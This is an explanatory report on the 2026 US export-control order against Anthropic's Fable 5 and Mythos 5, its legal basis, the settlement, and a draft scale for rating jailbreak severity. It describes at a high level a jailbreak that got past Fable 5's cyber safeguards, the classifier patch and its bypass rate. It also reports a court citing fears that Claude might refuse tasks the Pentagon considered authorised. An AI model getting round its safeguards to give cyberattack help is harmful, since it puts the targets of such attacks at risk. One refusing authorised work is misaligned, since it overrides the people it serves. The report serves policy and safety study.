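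Anthropic had stated its position on 12 June, the day before Sacks posted. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow, non-universal jailbreak, and called the order a misunderstanding. It also said that no one had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop the whole industry from releasing new ones.

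Anthropic knew more than the phrase "verbal evidence" might suggest. The phrase describes what officials supplied, but according to the same statement, the company had also reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order. It could therefore check the technical claims itself, even if officials had not explained why those claims alarmed them.

The administration and Anthropic agree that officials asked the company to take Fable 5 down and that it kept the model running until the letter arrived. They disagree about whether it also refused to fix the flaw. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve it. Both sources spoke anonymously.

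Anthropic probably could not have trained a new classifier that afternoon. It could have tried a stopgap, such as stronger safety instructions, or taken Fable 5 offline while it worked on a patch. It seems to have thought the flaw too minor to justify taking the model offline, which is close to what Sacks accused it of.

Much of the dispute arose because the two sides measured severity differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quoted Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks was judging by what Mythos can do, so any way around its safeguards looked serious. Anthropic considered what the researchers had actually obtained with this jailbreak, which it thought was trivial.

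One official gave Axios a different reason for keeping Fable 5 locked down, saying the government needed time, perhaps a few weeks, to harden its own national security systems. Anthropic could not have met that condition by changing its classifiers. Another official said other companies' models were not comparable threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. This would explain why the government did not restrict GPT-5.5, even if that model could find the same flaws.

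The two sides also differ over what happened before the launch. One source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government did not object. Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval. An administration official said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had indeed said publicly at launch that jailbreaks were likely, but the developer of any other model on sale would also have known that one could happen.

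### The report of a China-linked group

The Semafor article *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 13 June that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Albergotti attributed this to one person familiar with the matter and wrote that it was unclear which organisation had gained access, how, and how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

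Other outlets repeated the claim without adding evidence, and it changed as it spread. Nolan described a suspicion that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. In the version of his article updated that evening, Albergotti described a suspicion about access to Mythos and did not connect it with the jailbreak.

The claim that a Chinese group got into Mythos remains unconfirmed. According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter was about the risk that foreign military intelligence users would deploy the models, not about something they had already done. The suspicion might have begun with the South Korean company, because the White House told Axios that Mythos had reached a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. But Anthropic had given that company access through Glasswing. Some outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

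### The talks in Washington

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic had arrived in Washington. On Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, and Cairncross joined them. Political Wire's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds with the White House* (2026) quoted a Wired report that the talks ended with the controls still in place. Officials still believed that users could disable some of Fable 5's guardrails and reach Mythos's stronger abilities. By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

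The impasse may have arisen partly because officials, according to press accounts, insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside experts consider impossible at present. On 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. Under such a framework, Anthropic could admit that Fable 5 had jailbreaks and still argue that the model was safe enough to sell.

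Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) described an unusually large effort for one technical problem. The Commerce Department led the discussions, which included the NSA, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer. According to the article, personality clashes and poor communication made the dispute worse. Anthropic changed both its safeguards and its negotiators. Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction.

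### Testing weaker models on the same flaws

Anthropic spent part of those two weeks checking whether the bypass had given the researchers anything they could not have got elsewhere. The company tested less capable models on the vulnerabilities from the Amazon report and published the results on 30 June.

| What Fable 5 did in the Amazon report | Which weaker models could do the same |
|---|---|
| Identified the vulnerabilities | Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
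| Showed how to exploit one of them | Every model tested, including those three, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT-5.4 |

The second result is more striking because Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models. If Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit, Fable 5's success shows very little about Fable 5 itself. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models and had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

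Anthropic ran these tests on its own product during a dispute, and it did not publish how many attempts each model needed. More importantly, the Amazon researchers used known flaws that weaker models can also find. The tests therefore show that this output gave an attacker almost no uplift, but they do not show whether the same technique would have worked on a flaw that only Fable 5 could find, which is the case Sacks seems to have feared.

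Anthropic's conclusion had some outside support. Security experts who signed an open letter against the order said GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi could do the same kind of code review. Kahn also noted that the jailbreak, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, which is to find several vulnerabilities and chain them into a complete attack without human help.

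### The new classifier

Anthropic patched the bypass even though it thought the flaw was minor. Working with the government, it trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, not to jailbreaks in general, and an attacker who knows about the patch would presumably try something else. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the technique but right about the side effect. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, because people often ask models to repair faulty code.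 Anthropic did not say how much more often.

The patch does little to stop an attacker from finding the flaws in the Amazon report. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic had just reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. The patch would help mainly with harder flaws that perhaps only Fable 5 could find.

CAISI's favourable verdict covered the original safeguards as well as the patched ones. This is awkward for the administration, because Lutnick had restricted the model while the original safeguards were in place. However, the public knows of the verdict only through Anthropic, which published it the day the government lifted the controls. Safeguards can also be very strong overall and still have a weakness in one place.

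### Partial approval and full return

Mythos 5 came back first. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted the letter's terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

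*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the approval covered more than 100 companies and institutions. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month, so many of them had to wait.

The government first released the model with fewer safeguards, although the complaint had been about a weakness in Fable 5's. This order is consistent with Lutnick's stated concern, which was diversion, meaning that the models might end up with the wrong users. Officials could examine a list of a hundred organisations and remove names from it, which they could not do with the general public. The list also solved the nationality problem, since any employee of an approved organisation could use the model, whatever their nationality.

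Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June. He said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The article added that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The new classifier presumably helped, but it was only part of the settlement.

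Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, a little over 18 days after Willison's script failed. Access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow as quickly as possible. Most paying subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July and had to buy credits after that.

### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic published four commitments alongside the announcement.

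| Commitment | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|
| Access before release | Let designated government partners test its most advanced models and their safeguards early, with Anthropic staff to help |
| Information sharing | Notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, hand over new safeguards for independent testing, and share its threat reports before publishing them |
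| Joint research | Create teams to work on government priorities, and provide computing power and red-teaming expertise |
| A common standard | Work with the government and other companies towards voluntary security and testing standards for the whole industry |

Some of this extended existing work, since Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Anthropic also asked that the eventual rules become law and apply equally to all frontier developers.

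In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them early, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to help work out protocols covering both its current models and later ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The reporting commitment sounds broader than Anthropic's own promise, which covered only significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

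Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The company had in places called its proposals voluntary, but it now had a strong reason to honour them. Neither Anthropic's list nor Reuters' account of the letter includes a promise to take a model down when officials ask, which is what they had wanted on 12 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result an "uneasy truce" and pointed out that Anthropic could hardly risk another shutdown while preparing to sell shares to the public.

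### Customers and cyber defenders

Ordinary customers could move their work to Opus 4.8, which was less capable but still available to them. Software that specified Fable 5 by name stopped working until its developers changed the setting. The order came without notice, and for two weeks Anthropic could not tell its customers when the model would return. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quoted Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who thought anything longer than a temporary interruption would be bad news for US technology firms and for hopes of very rapid AI adoption.

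Cybersecurity professionals protested most loudly. On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. More than 80 people had signed by Monday, 15 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 the next day. The signatories, who included staff of Nvidia, Adobe and Google, argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. SC Media quoted a security executive, Edgard Capdevielle of Nozomi Networks, making the similar point that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

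Parts of the letter are in tension. Its signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders already used other models for the same work. If so, losing Fable 5 for a few weeks should not have hurt defenders much. Fable 5's classifiers also blocked a lot of legitimate security work, as the signatories complained. The loss of Mythos 5 was probably more serious, because Glasswing members used it without the cyber safeguards to look for flaws in important systems.

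The government also seems to have lost some access. Defense One (2026) reported an official's claim that the NSA's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their authority came through Glasswing. If the Post's account is also right, the NSA had been pushing for the kind of controls that then hindered its own work.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon in its publicity. This criticism has some merit, because Anthropic had told the public in April that Mythos was too dangerous to sell, and then had to persuade officials in an afternoon that a weakness in its safeguards was minor. But Anthropic had also said at launch that it expected such weaknesses, and it would not have been safer to leave the company alone if it had never mentioned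 the danger.

Nolan quoted Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that the order could also discourage AI labs from being transparent with officials about their models. An engineer told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". A researcher who finds a small flaw might now hesitate to report it if doing so could lead to a worldwide shutdown.

### Allied countries

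Lutnick's order made no exception for allies. Anthropic already blocked its products in China, so most of the people who lost access were Americans or users in friendly countries. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call".

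Several of these politicians concluded that Europe needs sovereign AI, meaning models and computing infrastructure under its own control. The shutdown is good evidence that access to American models can end within hours, but weaker evidence that a country should build its own. Doing so would be expensive and might produce a worse model than the older American ones that stayed available throughout. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, with Trump in the room, Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

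The order also conflicted with the administration's plans to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that the strategy behind the AI export programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers in Washington (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, along with everyone else. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5, because the approval of 26 June covered only American organisations. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners.

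## Whether the June order was lawful, and who could challenge it

Anthropic got the controls on its models lifted by negotiating, and no court ruled on whether Lutnick had the power to impose them. The question still matters because he reserved the right to reimpose the controls and because Commerce could send a similar letter to any other American lab. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), he took the unprecedented step of stretching laws about transfers of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model.

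### Export controls and the "is informed" letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover information as well as physical goods, so a company may need a licence to email a machine's design abroad.

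BIS can also notify a single company privately, by letter, that it now needs a licence for a specified export. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the notice and public comment that usually precede a federal rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

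The June order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), which covers releases of controlled technology or source code to them. An engineer on a work visa counts as a foreign person, but one with a green card does not. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that the rule could also affect Anthropic's customers. A customer's foreign employee might use Fable 5 through an internal coding tool without logging in to Claude.

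### What Lutnick cited

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* gives a full account of its terms. The licence requirement also covered moving either model between or within foreign countries. Anthropic could apply for a licence through BIS's ordinary online system, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in a later letter.

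Lutnick did not set out a full legal argument, but the letter implies one with four premises:

1. BIS may impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter.
2. There was an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models.
3. The models are an emerging technology on which Commerce may set interim controls.
4. Giving a foreign national access to a model is an export of that model.

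The power to act by private letter is the least doubtful of these. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. As S&P Global reported, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that officials increasingly make major policy in private letters to individual companies. That is a good objection to the practice, but it does not show that it is illegal.

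Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 for the military-intelligence risk. That section concerns military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the section an odd basis for an order that also covered people from every other country, and noted that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

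Commerce can argue that the order had to reach beyond the listed countries because the section also covers the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could presumably open an account through a front company in Portugal, which a ban limited to those countries would miss. But the same officer could use a front company in Delaware, whose American staff the order left free to use both models. And if a risk of diversion justifies cutting off the whole world, it is hard to see which widely sold software Commerce could not restrict in the same way.

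Lutnick's other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Frontier AI models probably fit that description, but there is a procedural difficulty. On 18 June four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the same section requires. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability.

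Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. However, he was comparing "is informed" letters with licence applications, which does not settle whether § 4817 separately requires one. The word "interim" helps Commerce, since a temporary control would be of little use if it had to wait for months of consultation.

### Weights as the export

Even if Commerce is right about all this, it still has to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein thought the model weights fit export law most clearly because they are the technology itself.

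There is also some precedent in a Biden administration rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, though commentators often describe it as already rescinded. Commerce may not need the rule, because it can use an "is informed" letter for items that are not on its public control list.

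This theory does not explain why Anthropic had to cut off a hospital in London or a programmer in Toronto, because customers never receive the weights. A control on weights would stop Anthropic from copying them to a data centre abroad. It would also apply to foreign employees who work directly with the weights, some of whom, as Rozenshtein pointed out, might be the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

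### Dangerous outputs as the export

Rozenshtein suggested that the government's real concern was what the model writes. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for the development or use of other controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 explains to someone in another country how to build such software, the explanation could be controlled technology. This theory helps Commerce because nobody disputes that Anthropic sends Fable 5's outputs to users.

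Lutnick's letter, however, imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name, not on their outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Most answers, such as a contract summary for a French lawyer, would not help anyone build such an item.

Commerce would therefore have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's classifiers could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review adds another difficulty, that a user has at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet written. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

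### Access to the running model as the export

The order makes most sense if letting a foreigner use the model counts as exporting it. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic was sending the model out of the country when people abroad used it, and "releasing" the model to foreigners who used it in the United States.

Commerce may argue, as the Harvard Law Review noted, that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a rival lab could acquire some of the model's abilities from its answers without obtaining the weights. Anthropic can hardly dismiss this risk, because it has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs have used distillation.

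BIS's own past positions are the main obstacle. In a 2016 rule, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not "reveal" the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, much like a customer of any other cloud service, and never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

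The deemed-export rule's treatment of ordinary software is another problem for the distillation argument. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the translated version that computers run and people can barely decipher. Yet a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable 5 one either.

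This comparison is good but imperfect. Reverse engineering is slow and inefficient, while distillation has apparently worked well enough for Anthropic to complain about it publicly. Commerce could reasonably say that the risk is no longer theoretical. But a control aimed at distillation would presumably target accounts that send huge numbers of questions, while Lutnick's order also covered people who asked only one.

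Anthropic would have had a further defence under § 734.7, which exempts software that has been widely disseminated. It seems Commerce could treat selling access to Fable 5 as an export only if selling access counts as releasing the model. But in that case Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to nearly anyone willing to pay, and the exemption might apply. Commerce could reply that Anthropic never disseminated the model freely, because it blocks users in China and tries to prevent distillation. The exemption would be much less likely to cover Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

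### Why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). The bill would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Its supporters were mostly worried about chips. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one through a cloud provider, because export controls have not traditionally applied to remote use.

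The bill weakens Commerce's case, because the House would not have needed it if using an American system from abroad were already an export. This inference is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass bills to clarify the law, and a court might give little weight to what one chamber thought in 2026 about a 2018 Act. The bill also would not have made the June order lawful by itself. It covers remote access to controlled technology, so Commerce would still have needed a valid reason to control Fable 5.

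After the order, officials and legislators still treated remote access as a gap. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), one of them, Josh Gottheimer, said adversaries must not be able to rent what they cannot buy.

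In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself issued an interim rule on remote use of advanced chips and servers, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It took effect on 19 November.

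The rule concerns chips and does not mention a licence to use a model. It is still useful evidence, because BIS attached the requirement to the hardware and what the data centre does with it, when it would have been simpler to declare that renting a computer is an export. That suggests BIS was not confident of the theory it needed in June.

### Other powers the government might have used

The Treasury has broader powers in some respects under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most American sanctions. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials" such as books and films, and an AI model's answers might qualify. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. An earlier executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology would fit no better, because it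 was designed to restrict imports.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review disagreed about the order, partly because they had different information. On 15 June, before anyone had published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the government had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework. The Harvard essay, written after the letter came out, called the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. Both may be right about different parts of the order. Commerce seems to have a fairly strong legal basis for applying the order to the weights and the foreign staff who handle them. It has a much weaker basis for applying it to ordinary users, who were nearly all of the people affected.

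### The suit by Legion LegalTech

The first challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. It sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could never recover the market position it was losing to competitors. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction while the case was pending.

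Legion had to explain why it could sue over a letter that was not addressed to it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it relied on its contractual right to use Fable 5. The government might have replied that Legion's American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality, but that argument would not have worked against the Canadian developers, whom the order plainly covered.

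The complaint argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA, and that the models were informational materials. Challenging the limits of Commerce's powers was probably the natural choice, because ECRA exempts most actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore could not have won just by showing that the order was unreasonable or badly explained.

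Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, and no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful or who could challenge it. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said afterwards that the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). She had reason to present the suit as more than one customer's complaint, but she was right that the question remained open.

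Anthropic was not a party to Legion's suit and does not appear to have filed its own against the June order. When reporters asked about Legion's case, Anthropic referred them to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter.

### Anthropic's fight over the Pentagon label

Anthropic had shown it was willing to sue the same administration. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would label the company a supply chain risk, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

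Hegseth applied the label under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the label in two courts, and it has had opposite results.

| | Label under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Label under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
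| First ruling | Blocked the label on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued | Refused to pause the label on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Latest reported position | Press expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case; no decision by 20 November |

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it the notice and hearing that the Constitution requires. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after Hegseth had announced the result. Officials first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation.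 They later backed away from this claim because Anthropic has no access to the model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

The D.C. Circuit judged the danger very differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keeping it out of defence work, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

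Anthropic argued in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their reading when the record in Congress pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

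Governments have wide freedom to choose their suppliers, and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could drop Claude whenever it liked. Lutnick's June order restricted what Anthropic could sell to everyone else, which should need a clearer legal basis. But retaliation would probably have been harder to prove in a suit over the June order than in the Pentagon case. Hegseth celebrated the order in public, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. However, Lutnick could point to a technical report from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, and he lifted the controls within three weeks.

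### Why a company may comply first

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's label while still selling Claude to its other customers, but keeping Fable 5 running while it challenged the export order would have risked the criminal penalties that Lutnick had threatened. Complying does not prevent a company from suing later, so Anthropic could have switched the models off on Friday and gone to court on Monday, but it chose to send engineers to Washington instead.

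One reason for Anthropic to negotiate was that suing might not have been faster. The California court took 17 days to block the Pentagon's measures, which is very fast for a lawsuit, and Anthropic had Fable 5 back 19 days after Lutnick's letter without suing. A court might also have refused to pause the order while it heard the case. When the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the Pentagon label in April, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in wartime, as MeriTalk reported. The June order harmed many people besides Anthropic, so a court might have weighed the harms differently, but the company could not count on that.

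Even a court victory might not have lasted, because a judge who found a flaw in the letter could have left Commerce free to write a better one. Judge Lin's first ruling similarly left the Pentagon free to take any lawful action against Anthropic. Officials could also offer things that a court probably would not, such as the 26 June approval for a list of named organisations. In the approval letter, Lutnick still used the language of exports and licences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic got part of its service back without either side conceding the legal dispute.

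William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that the most likely outcome was a technical settlement, in which the company would add defences and testing until officials were satisfied. He doubted that the fix would be permanent.

It would also have been awkward for Anthropic to ask a judge to rule that the government lacked a power the company's chief executive thought it should have. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted safeguards against arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic could fairly have argued that Lutnick's letter had none.

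Anthropic settled, which left Commerce's reading of the law untested, and BIS has already used that to its advantage. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next lab cooperate with its voluntary scheme for sharing models before release. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate.

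## Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Lutnick and Anthropic settled the June dispute without agreeing on how serious the Amazon finding had been. Sacks thought it opened the way to a cyber weapon, Anthropic called it minor, and they had no definition they both accepted. The word "jailbreak" added to the confusion because people use it both for a trick that gets a model to repeat a textbook and for one that gets it to break into a bank. Willison (2026) complained that non-technical decision-makers had heard for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

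When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, it argued that companies had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to deal with first, and governments had none for when to act. It expected the problem to get worse within months as more labs released models with strong cyber abilities. It was already drafting a common severity scale with Glasswing partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers' report had led to the shutdown.

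Officials seem to have wanted something similar, because a joint framework for judging jailbreaks was reportedly part of the deal under negotiation in mid-June. But in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models and decided not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A company can therefore publish its reasons for calling a jailbreak minor without knowing what officials would count as serious.

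### The four axes

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in the first days of July and asked for criticism. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause serious harm.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
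|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
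| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The assessor scores capability gain from 0 to 4 by comparing what the jailbroken model produced with what an attacker could already get from scanners, public collections of exploits and other AI models. The score also depends on the quality of the output. If a model lists 50 possible flaws in a program and only two are real, the score should be lower, because an attacker would still need an expert to pick out those two.

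Breadth matters because an attacker can reuse a technique that works on many targets. Real attacks also take several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to work at each one.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse because both involve skill, but the first concerns skill in cybersecurity and the second concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that took a very good prompter several days to reproduce, but yielded an exploit that would impress a professional, would score high on capability gain and low on ease. A prompt that anyone could paste in to get a beginner's tutorial would score low on capability gain and high on ease.

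Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the discoverability scale also has a middle level, for techniques that a standard red-teaming effort would find. A technique's score can change quickly without any change to the model. A technique that scored 0 while its finder kept it private would get the full score once somebody posted it online.

### From four scores to one level

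The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level.

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or Informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores fits that intention if each point multiplies the danger by the same factor. If each point tripled the danger, for example, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be 27 times as dangerous, whichever scores the points came from.

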